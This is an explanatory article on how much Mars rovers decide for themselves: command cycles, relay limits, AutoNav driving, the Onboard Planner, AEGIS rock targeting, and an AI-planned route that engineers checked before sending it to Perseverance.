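# Robotic scientific autonomy in planetary exploration: what robots can and cannot do without human judgement

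## How science is done through a robot on another planet

Planetary field science is the study of another world's rocks, soil and air from its surface. On Mars, scientists do this with rovers, which are wheeled robots that carry cameras, drills and spectrometers (instruments that identify elements or minerals from the light, X-rays or particles a material gives off or reflects). A science team on Earth chooses what a rover examines and interprets the data it returns. Robotic scientific autonomy means letting software make some of those choices, usually because the robot is too far away for people to make every choice in time.

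NASA runs two rovers on Mars from its Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. Curiosity, which landed in Gale crater in 2012, is about the size of a car, has a mass of 899 kilograms and draws its power from radioactive decay (Gaines, Doran and colleagues, 2016, *Productivity Challenges for Mars Rover Operations*). Its mast holds the Mastcam cameras and ChemCam, which fires a laser at a rock and identifies the rock's elements from the flash. Its arm carries an X-ray spectrometer called APXS and a drill, which supplies rock samples to two analysis instruments inside the rover. Curiosity was still working in June 2026, nearly 5,000 sols after landing (a sol is a Martian solar day, about 24 hours 40 minutes).

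Perseverance landed in Jezero crater, near an ancient river delta, on 18 February 2021. Its mission is to look for signs of ancient life, collect samples that a later mission might bring to Earth, and prepare for human visitors. The rover's mast carries stereo navigation cameras (NavCams), which map the surrounding ground, and SuperCam, a successor to ChemCam that also measures reflected visible and infrared light and has a telescopic camera and a microphone. The arm carries a coring drill and PIXL, an X-ray spectrometer that maps the elements in a small patch of rock.

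### One command cycle

A command cycle is one round of sending a plan to the robot, letting it act, receiving its data and deciding what to do next. For Perseverance, this normally takes one sol. Controllers send the plan over a direct radio link in the morning, when Earth is above the rover's horizon.

*The Mars 2020 On-Board Planner* (Gaines, 2022) describes an example sol that begins when the plan arrives at about 10:00 local time. The rover first does science where it spent the night. Heaters warm the mast, SuperCam fires its laser at a set of points on a chosen rock, and the cameras take pictures. The rover then drives, photographs its new surroundings, and radios the images to an orbiter when one passes overhead. It sleeps for most of the rest of the sol, waking for more relay passes and to download data from the weather station.

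The orbiter sends the data on to the Deep Space Network, NASA's set of large antennas on Earth. Engineers check the rover's state and how much of the plan it completed. Scientists study the new images and pick targets, the specific rocks, patches of soil or other features that an instrument will point at or touch. Engineers then write and check the commands. *Results from the First Year and a Half of Mars 2020* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2023) reports that the robotics team alone supplies hundreds or thousands of commands for nearly every sol. The daily plan also has to fit within a plan for the next five to seven sols and a campaign plan that covers roughly 30 to 120 sols.

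*Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that Curiosity and the two rovers before it began their missions with two shifts of staff working 16 hours per planning cycle. Perseverance's managers wanted a single five-hour shift from the day of landing. A plan had to satisfy some 800 flight rules, and people had to check most of them because software checked only about 60 at that point.

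### Light delay, relay passes and late data

Mars is more than 140 million miles from Earth on average, according to L3Harris (2026), which makes the rover's relay radio. Light takes about twelve and a half minutes to cover that distance, compared with little more than a second to the Moon and over an hour to Saturn. A question to the rover and its answer therefore take at least 25 minutes, so nobody can steer it with a joystick. The delay alone would still allow many exchanges in a day, and the one-sol cycle comes mainly from other causes.

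Limited bandwidth is one constraint on doing science through a rover. A rover's direct link to Earth is good enough for commands but very slow for data. Before Curiosity's launch, JPL's *Communications With Earth* listed that rover's direct rate as 500 to 32,000 bits per second, compared with up to 2 million to an orbiter. A 100-million-bit image would take 50 seconds to reach an orbiter at the top rate. Sent straight to Earth, it would take from 52 minutes to more than two days of continuous transmission. Perseverance sends 99.9% of its science data through orbiters, according to JPL.

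An orbiter is overhead for only part of the sol. Curiosity typically had three to five relay passes per sol when Gaines and colleagues studied it. The most important is what the team calls the "decisional" pass, the last one whose data will reach Earth before the next planning shift starts. Before that pass, the rover has to take every picture the planners need, and the pictures have to fit within the expected data volume. Afterwards the rover should stay where it is, because driving further would make the pictures useless for aiming instruments.

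The relay network is also old and shrinking. In June 2026, *Mars orbiter MAVEN is lost, NASA confirms* (Bartels, 2026) reported the loss of MAVEN, an important part of the network. Four orbiters remain, one of them a backup. Then on 30 October, Perseverance's main relay radio failed to communicate with the rover's computer, and engineers found the spare transmitting at about half its proper power. As of 22 November, the rover was using its slow direct link to Earth, and its instruments and cameras were idle so that diagnostic data could get through, according to *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (Jspace News, 2026). Mars Odyssey, one of the four orbiters, was also out of service because a reaction wheel it needs for pointing had stalled. The mission team hoped to have the rover doing science again by the end of November, according to *Trouble at Mars* (Wall, 2026).

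The difference in day length between Mars and Earth disrupts planning even when every radio works. A sol is about 40 minutes longer than an Earth day, so the rover's end-of-day data arrive later each day, cycling through all 24 hours in about five weeks. Gaines estimates that a third to a half of the time, the data arrive too late for the team to write a plan before the rover's next morning, unless people work through the night. The team then plans two or more sols at once. Operators call the later sols "restricted" because they can safely plan little activity for a rover whose position and surroundings they have not yet seen.

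### The hours after a drive

Rovers lose science time on ordinary driving days too, though restricted sols are an extreme case. When a drive ends, there is often time and energy left for science, and the rover is among rocks that no one on Earth has seen up close. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) explains why SuperCam cannot simply fire at whatever is in front of it. Each laser point covers only 1 to 2 millimetres, and a whole row of points covers a few centimetres, on a rock that is typically 2 to 7 metres away. The telescope also needs a fair estimate of the distance before it can focus. Both the aim and the distance come from NavCam images, which must be taken after the drive because older ones show the scene from the wrong place. If only people can pick targets, SuperCam has to wait until the images have reached Earth and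 a new plan has come back.

Gaines and colleagues measured how much capacity went unused in three of Curiosity's campaigns. They found enough spare energy and idle waking time for another 72 hours of campaign work over 19 sols at Pahrump Hills, and for 62 and 70 hours over 24 sols each in the other two, an average of about three hours a sol. On 12 of the 67 sols, the team made little progress on the campaign because it had no data from the most recent drive.

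Software that picks targets could not recover all of those hours. Some were a safety margin in case an activity ran long, and others went unused because the planners ran out of time to write commands. The study left out drilling campaigns and describes how people operated Curiosity about a decade ago. JPL has since given Perseverance two programs that use part of the spare time. AEGIS picks rocks for SuperCam after a drive, and the Onboard Planner reschedules the day's activities as time and energy allow.

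### The decisions in field science

Picking a rock is only one of the decisions that a field geologist makes. In rough order, and with whoever makes each of them on Mars today, they are:

1. Where to go: the science team picks the destination, and the rover can find its own safe path between waypoints (fixed locations on the planned route).
2. What to look at: the science team, except that AEGIS can choose after a drive, by preferences that scientists have set.
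3. How long to measure: the science team, except that PIXL can lengthen a reading by rules written on Earth.
4. What to sample: the science team; the rover does the drilling and sealing.
5. What it means: scientists on Earth.
6. When to change the question: scientists on Earth.

The order of decisions matters because each one needs better data than the last. Curiosity's scientists could tell from distant images that an area was worth a visit, but they needed pictures taken on arrival to pick a rock, and engineers then had to confirm that the rover was standing firmly enough to use its arm. Each step can take a command cycle. In *Rover Science Autonomy in Planetary Exploration*, Noe Dobrea, Banks and colleagues (2025) point out that a team working this way rarely gets a complete picture of a site and may miss important observations. They argue that a rover that could interpret its own measurements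 could use far more data than it has the bandwidth to send.

Curiosity's campaign at Marias Pass is an example of the last decision on the list. The team went there to study the contact between two rock formations. Partway through, readings from places the rover had already left showed unexpectedly high levels of silica and hydrogen. The team turned the rover round, although this wasn't in the plan and took several sols. Its scientists concluded that the silica came from one of the most recent interactions between water and rock seen in Gale crater, and the finding shaped what they studied later in the mission. Somebody had to notice that the readings were odd and judge that investigating them was worth more than the work already scheduled.

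### Automation and science autonomy

Writers on rovers use "autonomous" to mean very different things. *AI for Science in Space* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automation from science autonomy, which it calls "scientific autonomy". Automation is carrying out a defined procedure, which may include feedback, branches and recoveries that people designed in advance. Science autonomy is delegated authority to decide, within set goals and limits, what evidence to gather or what it means.

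By this test, some of the rovers' most impressive feats are automation. Perseverance can cut a core, move it inside its body and seal it in a tube within one command cycle, which took earlier rovers several sols, but people choose the rock. PIXL staying longer on one spot is much less striking, but the evidence determines what the instrument measures next, so a small scientific decision has passed to the machine. Long drives without human help are also automation. They bring more rocks within reach, but Wang and colleagues warn that covering more distance does not prove that the science is better.

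People still set the goals when a robot has science autonomy. When JPL staff discussed whether the Onboard Planner might replace operators, one answer was, "Have to have someone to put intent into the system."

It is also easy to confuse where data comes from with where it is processed or acted on. Data from Mars may be processed in an office in California, and any action that follows may happen on Mars, on Earth or not at all. AEGIS takes its image, runs its software and points its laser all on Mars. A model on Earth that sorts Martian spectra after they arrive is also AI working on Mars data, but it controls nothing, and its results can affect the rover only through a later plan. When Curiosity's drill developed a fault, people on Earth worked out a new way to drill and the rover carried it out. Computing on Earth has the advantage of bigger machines and experts who can check the output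 before anyone acts on it, but only onboard computing can use the hours between the end of a drive and the next plan.

### Completed actions and valid evidence

A rover may follow its plan exactly and still produce nothing useful. Wang and colleagues give the examples of a pump that runs on command but delivers an unknown amount of liquid, and a spectrometer that returns a clean reading from the wrong target. They call evidence valid if it answers the intended question under known conditions.

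People on Earth have found several problems with Curiosity's observations by examining the data. At Marias Pass, some of ChemCam's laser shots missed the rock that the scientists had chosen, and the team retook some images because the light had been poor. On another campaign, the team had to repeat an APXS measurement of a pile of drilled powder, which delayed other work by a sol.

A robot that chose its own next step would have to detect failed measurements without human help and treat them differently from negative results. If a spectrometer finds no carbonate in the right rock, a hypothesis that predicted carbonate there becomes less likely. If the laser hit the soil beside the rock, the hypothesis is as likely as it was before. Software that recorded both results as "no carbonate" would wrongly count the second against the hypothesis, and the robot might drive away from a rock it had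 never measured.

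## Driving and scheduling without instructions from Earth

Perseverance covers most of its distance under AutoNav, a program that uses the rover's cameras to steer it between waypoints. A second program, the Onboard Planner, sets the start time of each activity in the day's plan and changes it when conditions differ from the forecast. Both programs run on the rover, so they can respond within seconds or minutes to terrain and temperatures that nobody on Earth knows about yet. People still write the list of activities and choose the waypoints, although in December 2025 engineers used an AI model on Earth to do most of the waypoint planning for two drives.

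### How AutoNav steers

Before a drive, engineers send the rover its waypoints and a set of keep-out zones, which are areas that it must not enter. AutoNav then runs a loop while the wheels are turning:

1. **Stereo images.** Two navigation cameras, side by side, photograph the ground ahead. A rock appears in a slightly different place in each picture, and the size of the shift gives its distance.
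2. **Height map.** The software turns these distances into a three-dimensional map of the ground. Perseverance measures 600,000 points with every look, compared with 20 for Sojourner, NASA's first Mars rover.
3. **Candidate paths.** It lays out several possible paths across the map towards the next waypoint.
4. **Safety check.** It rules out paths that run into an obstacle, enter a keep-out zone or would tilt the rover beyond a limit that engineers have set.
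5. **Choice.** It selects one of the clear paths and tells the wheels how to steer along it.
6. **Repeat.** New images extend the map as the rover moves, and the path can change from moment to moment.

The current software looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. That is far enough to steer round a boulder but not to spot a dead end 50 metres away, so the rover needs waypoints that lead around the dead end.

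The rover also needs to measure how far it has moved. Counting wheel turns is unreliable because wheels slip in sand. Perseverance photographs the ground every metre or so and tracks how features shift between pictures, a method called visual odometry. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover has used this method on more than 99% of its driving and that it has worked 99.83% of the time.

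Perseverance does all this computing while driving at or near its top speed. In 2023, it crossed Snowdrift Peak, a boulder field about half a kilometre wide. NASA estimates that its earlier rovers would have taken roughly three times as long. Up to December 2025, Perseverance averaged 93 metres an hour when AutoNav could choose the path and 82 when it followed a path from Earth. The comparison somewhat favours AutoNav, because engineers had to steer the rover themselves through some of the most difficult ground.

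### Distance driven and the 2026 record

On 11 October 2026, Perseverance's odometer reached 45.22 kilometres, passing Opportunity's 45.16 kilometres, the previous record for any vehicle on another world. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) notes that Opportunity took almost 15 years to cover that distance and Perseverance took five and a half. Perseverance's longest drive in one sol was 411.7 metres, on 19 June 2025, and AutoNav steered 403 of those metres.

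JPL states that Perseverance has driven more than 90% of its distance with AutoNav evaluating the terrain. For Spirit and Opportunity, the figure was about 5%. Curiosity had driven about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026).

However, AutoNav did not choose the path for all of that 90%. A breakdown by Maimone and colleagues shows that by December 2025 the rover had driven 75% of its distance in the mode that lets the software steer round obstacles. For another 23%, it followed the path from Earth regardless of what any onboard image processing found. The 90% probably includes drives on which the software mapped the ground without controlling the route. The 75% figure is a better measure of how often the rover picked its own way.

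Software only partly explains the record. Maimone and colleagues credit a second onboard computer that speeds up image processing, and a mission strategy that allows long drives between sampling sites. The 411.7-metre drive also took careful human preparation. The team scheduled it to start as soon as the motors were warm, and used the tilt of the ground to work out how late the rover could drive before the Sun shone into its cameras.

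### Where AutoNav fails

When Perseverance landed, it was set not to climb slopes steeper than 16 degrees while driving itself with its AutoNav software. Engineers had based this limit on how a test copy of Curiosity performed in pure sand, the worst case. The limit worked on the crater floor for three years. But from 20 March to 24 May 2024, the rover was among steeper slopes and denser rocks, and AutoNav could not drive at all. The software did not adjust its own limits. Engineers used simulations to work out which ones they could safely relax, and they rewrote parts of the navigation software. The rover later used AutoNav on slopes above 20 degrees.

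Loose ground is a harder problem, because a height map shows the shape of the surface but not how firm it is. In late 2024, Perseverance started up Summerland Trail, a slope of 15 to 20 degrees on the rim of Jezero crater. Planners expected an easy climb because the ground looked like other ground that rovers had crossed without trouble, but it gave so little grip that many drives stopped early. They then noticed rocks poking through on the northern side, guessed that it would be less slippery, and got the rover there by driving backwards and across the slope. Misjudging sand can strand a rover permanently, as happened to Spirit when it drove into a sand trap in 2009.

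Visual odometry has the opposite weakness, since it needs ground with visible detail. Near the top of the climb, the rover crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that the method failed 34 times, which was 42% of all its failures in the mission up to December 2025. These failures stopped the rover on two drives. For the third, planners switched off the usual protection and required only one successful measurement every 20 metres. The rover was not authorised to make these changes itself. The risk was reasonable because the ground was firm and planners knew that the rover was designed to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward.

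Sun glare still shortens the working day. When the route leads towards the Sun, the team parks the rover by mid-afternoon.

### Finding the rover's position

Small errors in visual odometry add up, and after a long drive Perseverance's estimate of its position could be wrong by as much as 35 metres, according to NASA. The rover might then stop because its estimate placed it too close to a hazard that was actually farther away. People on Earth would compare its pictures with images from orbit, work out where it was and send it the correct position, which could take a day or more. Universe Today's *NASA's Techno-Wizardry Grants The Perseverance Rover Greater Autonomy* gives the rover's longest autonomous drive under this arrangement as 699.9 metres over three days.

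Mars Global Localization lets a rover work out its own position by comparing its surroundings with an orbital map stored onboard. The rover stops and takes five pairs of stereo images, which together show the ground all around it. Software combines them into a single view from above and finds where that view best fits the map. The calculation takes about two minutes and locates the rover to within about 25 centimetres. When the developers tested the method on data from 264 earlier stops, it found the right position every time.

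The rover first used the program in regular operations on 2 February 2026, at the end of a 159-metre drive. The program runs on a commercial processor originally installed for communicating with the Ingenuity helicopter, which was not designed with radiation-resistant memory. Engineers found at least 46 memory cells that could change value at random. They block off the bad cells, run the calculation more than once, and accept a position only if two results agree to within about 10 centimetres. On 2 February, a memory error stopped the first attempt, and the next two gave identical answers. A second use on 16 February also succeeded.

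The rover can now locate itself without help from Earth, but only where engineers have supplied a map. NASA says it can drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, but the map engineers sent for the February drives covered only about a square kilometre. Daylight and energy also limit each drive. In October 2026, JPL still gave 412 metres as the longest distance in a single sol, which the rover had reached before it could locate itself. The ability is more likely to help on plans that cover several sols, where the rover would otherwise have to wait for people to tell it where it was.

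### Two routes planned by Claude

AutoNav drives the rover between waypoints, which people have placed for 28 years. Perseverance's planners study the terrain and lay out waypoints that are usually no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, JPL gave most of this work to Claude, Anthropic's vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Claude ran on Earth, so the rover carried no new software.

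Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the route. JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving rovers. Claude then examined images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera on an orbiter, and data on how steep the ground was. It marked features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and built a path between them out of ten-metre segments. After reviewing and revising its waypoints, it wrote them as commands in Rover Markup Language, the format JPL uses for its rovers.

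The engineers ran the commands through the simulation they use for every drive. It modelled more than 500,000 variables to predict where the rover would be at each stage and what hazards it would meet. The engineers also reviewed the route themselves and made minor changes. At one point the route ran through a narrow corridor between sand ripples. Pictures from the rover showed the ripples more clearly than those from orbit, and the drivers adjusted the route there.

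Humans had input into the route that the rover received, although JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes it as the work of an AI "without the input of human route planners". That description is true only of the first draft. JPL also says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, whereas Anthropic says that Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. The correction at the sand ripples is a small example of why those pictures matter.

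Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres in two and a half hours on 10 December. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the height map AutoNav built and the alternative paths it compared along the way. Claude planned the route from orbital data, in which small rocks are hard to see, and AutoNav responded to what the cameras detected on the ground. People chose the destination, prepared Claude's information, checked its output and decided to send the commands.

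The engineers estimate that using Claude this way would halve the time they spend planning a route. Two drives show that a general-purpose model can produce a route that passes JPL's normal checks with little correction, but they are too few to show how often it would make a serious mistake or whether the checks would catch it. The time saved would still be useful, because the rover's robotics team lost 25 people, about half its staff, to layoffs, budget cuts and other departures in the period that Maimone and colleagues studied. The mission replaced only 40% of them.

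### From a fixed timetable to the Onboard Planner

Until October 2023, engineers gave each of Perseverance's activities a fixed start time. They could not know exactly how long a drive would take or how cold a motor would be, so they assumed long durations and added a margin. When an activity finished early, the rover stayed awake and idle until the next start time. Staying awake wasted energy that Perseverance needed, because the rover uses more power when awake than its generator supplies and has to sleep through parts of the sol to recharge. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) reports that every Mars rover mission has had difficulty predicting how much time and energy activities will need.

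The Onboard Planner took over the timing of the rover's activities on 5 October 2023. Operators now send it a list of activities, each with a priority, an expected duration, a range of allowed start times, and requirements for energy, data storage and heating. One activity may depend on another. For example, the rover may take pictures of a drill hole only if the drilling worked. Operators also mark activities as mandatory or optional, and set the lowest battery charge they will accept during the plan and at its end.

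*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) explains how the program turns such a list into a schedule. The program takes one activity at a time and begins with the start times the operators allow. It removes any that would clash with activities already in the schedule, draw too much power at once or run the battery too low. It then picks one of the remaining times and adds the heating and waking time the activity needs.

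Heating is the most complicated part of scheduling. Motors and instruments must reach a safe temperature before use, and warming them takes more time and energy on a cold morning than in the afternoon. Two activities that use the same equipment can sometimes share one warm-up. The time and energy an activity needs therefore depend on when it happens and what comes before it.

The planner never moves an activity once it has placed it, a simplification called searching without backtracking. As a result, it can leave out an activity that would have fitted. Suppose a one-hour observation can start at any time between 10:00 and 14:00, and the planner puts it at 10:00. The next activity needs the same camera for half an hour and must start by 10:30. The planner leaves it out, although moving the first observation to 11:00 would have made room for both.

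JPL accepted this weakness to keep the calculation short, because the planner shares a slow computer with about 90 other tasks. In its first year, the planner took an average of six seconds to produce a schedule. Operators can also look for such problems in advance. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) describes tools on Earth that use the same core method as the rover and predict how it may handle a given plan.

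### When the schedule changes

The planner builds a new schedule when a plan takes effect and whenever the rover wakes. It also does so when the rover has to cancel an activity, or when one fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. A timer triggers a further update about once an hour while the rover is awake. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports an average of about 16 rounds of scheduling per sol, ranging from 5 to 55.

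Smaller changes do not need a new schedule. About once a second, a separate part of the software checks whether the next activity can start. It can start the activity early if the rover is idle, or delay it if the equipment isn't ready. If the delay becomes too long, it drops the activity and the planner makes a new schedule.

A simplified example, with invented times, shows the effect. The rover has to fire its laser at a rock, drive for two hours and then photograph its new surroundings for half an hour. Operators have allowed an hour for the laser work and let the drive begin any time after 10:30. They have also listed ten minutes of cloud pictures as optional. The first schedule leaves out the cloud pictures because they would keep the rover awake until 13:40 and leave the battery too low.

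The laser work takes only half an hour. The morning is also warmer than expected, so the wheel motors are ready at 10:40 instead of 11:00.

| Activity | Fixed timetable | Onboard Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Laser work | 10:00–10:30 | 10:00–10:30 |
| Waiting | 10:30–11:00 | 10:30–10:40 |
| Drive | 11:00–13:00 | 10:40–12:40 |
| Pictures after the drive | 13:00–13:30 | 12:40–13:10 |
| Optional cloud pictures | Left out | 13:10–13:20 |
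| Sleep begins | 13:30 | 13:20 |

With a fixed timetable, the rover waits half an hour and spends energy keeping its motors warm. The Onboard Planner starts the drive 20 minutes sooner. Because the laser work ended well ahead of time, the planner also makes a new schedule, and the cloud pictures now fit within the battery limit. The rover gets an extra observation and still goes to sleep ten minutes earlier. If the operators had wanted the rover to drive farther, they could have told it to keep driving until a set time or energy limit.

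### What the planner has achieved

By 25 September 2025, the Onboard Planner had carried out 384 plans over 656 sols (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). These plans included 11,864 activities that operators had requested, 17.4 kilometres of driving and the collection of eight rock cores. By December 2025, the totals had passed 700 sols, 12,000 activities and 20 kilometres of driving, according to a conference talk (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

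These totals don't show how much less the rover would have done without the planner. Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, report that idle time has fallen significantly since the change. The software has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026).

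Optional activities account for some of the extra work. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that the rover completed 96% of its optional activities, which added about 7.7% to the activities in its plans. Chien considers it more valuable that the rover can finish a plan with more charge in its battery. It can then avoid spending whole sols recharging, so a series of observations that depend on one another takes fewer sols. Counting optional activities doesn't measure that benefit, and it gives a quick picture of the sky the same weight as a long study of a rock.

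The planner has also improved driving. In its first year, it added nearly 800 metres to the rover's total distance and as much as 75 metres to a single drive. Some measurements are better too. SHERLOC, a spectrometer on the rover's arm that looks for organic compounds, works best at a particular temperature. To make sure it was warm enough, engineers using fixed timetables often heated it for too long. The planner can start heating it later and take the measurement closer to the ideal temperature.

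Gaines reports five flaws in the planner's software during the first year, two of which caused the rover to lose an activity. None stopped operators from using the planner for the next plan. As of September 2025, faults had never forced the mission to go back to fixed timetables.

The planner's limited powers help explain this record. It cannot change the times set aside for communicating with Earth. It starts activities with the same sort of command sequences that operators used before, and the protections against human mistakes also apply to the planner's. A poor schedule should reduce the science the rover does without endangering it.

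The new scheduling software was difficult to test because any task that finished early, or any warm morning, could change the schedule. Engineers could not try every possible sol, so they tested each ability separately and reran plans the rover had already carried out on Mars to see how the software would handle them. After three short trials on the rover itself between May and July 2023, and training for more than 150 staff, they made the software part of normal operations.

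### Earlier planners in space

Other spacecraft had planned their own activities before Perseverance. NASA's Remote Agent controlled the Deep Space 1 probe for 48 hours in 1999 as a demonstration. Later, JPL's CASPER software planned the work of Earth Observing-1, an Earth-orbiting satellite, for more than 12 years between 2003 and 2017. Reich and Chien point out that Perseverance is much more complex and valuable than these spacecraft. The weather on Mars is also more variable than conditions in orbit, and a rover's activities are less predictable than a satellite's. Long use of CASPER had shown that such software could be dependable, but JPL's engineers judged that the tests they had used for CASPER would not be enough for a rover.

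### The choice of what to study

AutoNav and the Onboard Planner leave people to judge the scientific value of a place. AutoNav's map records the height of the ground, so the software cannot distinguish a rock containing a rare mineral from an ordinary rock of the same shape. During the rover's climb out of Jezero crater, the science team wanted to reach some bedrock at a place called Midtoya. The rover's wheels slipped by more than 94% on the sandy slope, and the scientists decided to go elsewhere. They had to weigh what they might learn from the bedrock against the time needed to try to reach it and what they could learn at other sites. AutoNav could not make this comparison because it only has information about the shape of the ground.

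The Onboard Planner chooses between activities, but only by the priorities and limits that operators give it. It was in control in July 2024 when Perseverance drilled a core from Cheyava Falls, a rock with potential biosignatures (features that life could have made, but that need more evidence before anyone can tell whether it did). The planner made sure that the drill was warm, the battery had enough charge and the work happened at a suitable time. Scientists had picked the rock, and the planner would have scheduled the drilling in the same way if they had picked a neighbouring rock of no scientific value.

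## Choosing which rocks to examine

After a drive, AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) aims the rover's laser at whichever rock in view best matches a description scientists wrote in advance. Curiosity has used the program routinely since 2016 and Perseverance since 2022. By 11 May 2026, it had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance, according to NASA JPL.

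### Finding rocks in a picture

AEGIS starts with a photograph called the source image, which usually comes from the rover's navigation cameras. Operators decide before the drive which way the camera should point. An algorithm called Rockster then searches the image for objects that might be rocks.

*AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, by Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, describes how Rockster finds places where the picture changes sharply from light to dark and links them into lines. Many of these lines follow the horizon, markings on a rock or the texture of the soil rather than the outline of a rock. Rockster cuts the lines into smooth pieces and joins pieces whose ends lie close together. It then fills in the background. The fill cannot cross a complete outline, so any area inside one becomes a candidate target.

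Rockster, which looks for closed outlines in images, can find flat bedrock that a height map often misses because the rock lies level with the soil around it. Bedrock usually differs from soil in brightness, so it has a visible edge in the image. However, Rockster doesn't test whether an outlined object is a rock, so it can also pick out a small crater or a patch of soil.

Engineers usually run Rockster in a strict mode, which misses some rocks but produces fewer false detections. The rover will measure only one or two targets, so overlooking a few good rocks matters less than firing the laser at a shadow.

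AEGIS next measures each candidate's brightness, size and shape. Brightness is the average grey level of the pixels inside the outline. Size can be the area of the outline or the width of the largest circle that fits inside it. For shape, the program fits an ellipse to the candidate to see how elongated it is. It also divides the square of the perimeter by the area, which gives a high number for a jagged outline. Curiosity and Perseverance also use a pair of stereo images to calculate the distance to each candidate.

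These measurements are only a rough guide to geology. A rock's brightness can hint at its minerals, but a pale rock in shadow looks dark. Opportunity's version of AEGIS ranked candidates without distance data, so a small stone near the camera could score as highly for size as a boulder farther away.

The program then removes candidates that are too small for a row of laser points, more than about seven metres away, or whose distance the software could not measure well. It ranks the rest by a "scene profile", a group of settings that scientists can change for each run.

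The whole process takes two and a half to seven and a half minutes on the rover. A desktop computer processed a typical image in less than a second (Estlin, Gaines and colleagues, 2015, *Developing Autonomous Science Technology for the MSL Rover Mission*), but Curiosity's processor is far slower, and AEGIS is limited to 16 megabytes of the rover's memory.

### Three rocks under two profiles

Opportunity's version of AEGIS ranked its candidates with a short formula:

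f = α₁x₁ + βα₂x₂

Here, f is a candidate's score, and x₁ and x₂ are two of its measured features, such as brightness and size. Each α is either +1, which rewards a high value, or −1, which rewards a low one. The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much the second feature counts. Scientists choose the features, both α values and β.

Suppose a rover has stopped near a dark boulder, a pale slab and a white pebble. The table gives each rock an invented brightness and size on a scale from 0 to 1. Both profiles use brightness as the first feature and size as the second, with β set to 0.5. One profile rewards bright rocks and the other dark ones.

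| Rock | Brightness | Size | Score for "bright and large" | Score for "dark and large" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark boulder | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 | −0.2 + 0.45 = 0.25 |
| Pale slab | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 + 0.30 = 1.10 | −0.8 + 0.30 = −0.50 |
| White pebble | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 + 0.10 = 1.00 | −0.9 + 0.10 = −0.80 |

The first profile selects the slab and the second selects the boulder, even though the rocks and the picture are the same and only one sign in the formula has changed. If the scientists set the weight β to 0 in the first profile, size no longer counts and the pebble ranks first. They could prevent that by filtering out very small candidates before the ranking.

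Whether pale rocks are more worth studying than dark ones depends on what the scientists are trying to find out, not on the formula. They have to translate their question into features that the software can measure in a picture.

Perseverance's default profile favours pale outcrop, rock that is still where it formed. Outcrop in Jezero crater is usually paler than the soil around it. Where there is little or no outcrop, the profile often selects a loose stone. The team can change the profile in every plan, but Francis and colleagues report that a good one works across many kinds of terrain and can stay in use for a long time.

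### Aiming and firing the laser

Once AEGIS has selected a target, it calculates where to aim. On Curiosity, this is the centre of the largest circle that fits inside the rock's outline, which keeps the laser away from the edges. The software also positions the first laser point so that the whole group of points is centred on the rock. Perseverance typically fires 300 laser pulses at each target.

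The laser can turn the surface of a rock into plasma, so it could damage the rover. Sunlight entering the telescope could also damage the instrument. AEGIS therefore uses the current position of the arm and suspension to discard any target too close to the Sun or the rover's body. It also cancels the measurement if the wheels or arm have moved since it chose the target, because the rock may no longer be in the expected direction or the arm may be in the way.

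The rover's main software has separate protections that would block a dangerous command. The checks inside AEGIS still matter, because blocking a command would lose the measurement. As of May 2026, AEGIS had never triggered the main software's protections on Perseverance.

### Correcting the aim at small features

In its second mode, AEGIS helps the rover hit a small feature that people have already chosen, often a mineral vein less than five millimetres wide. The direction of Curiosity's mast is uncertain by about two milliradians, or roughly a tenth of a degree. At five metres, that is an error of one centimetre, enough to miss the vein.

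The rover first takes a close-up with the telescopic camera beside the laser. Rockster finds the outline of the vein in this picture, and AEGIS shifts the laser's aim onto the vein. The correction takes about a minute and a half. Without it, the team might have to examine the close-up on Earth and send new aiming commands, sometimes more than once, and each attempt would take a command cycle.

*Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) reports that the correction had improved the aim in every run up to that time and had sometimes prevented a miss. The evidence is limited, because operators used this mode only twice in its first year, according to NASA JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017). Francis calls it "pointing insurance". People still choose what to study, and the correction makes the rover more likely to measure it.

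### From Antarctica to Opportunity

Robots had begun to identify rocks for themselves before AEGIS reached Mars. In 2000, a Carnegie Mellon University robot called Nomad searched for meteorites on the Antarctic ice and told them apart from ordinary rocks. Researchers at JPL were developing a larger system called OASIS (Onboard Autonomous Science Investigation System). It analysed a rover's data to decide what to send to Earth first, and could interrupt the rover's plan to measure something promising. They tested it on research rovers in an outdoor yard.

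Parts of this work later ran on Mars rovers. Spirit and Opportunity received software that searched navigation camera images for dust devils, which are small whirlwinds. AEGIS grew out of the part of OASIS that found new targets, and engineers loaded it onto Opportunity in December 2009. They left out the OASIS scheduling software because it needed too much computing power, so people had to set aside rover time and energy for each run, even though AEGIS might not find a target.

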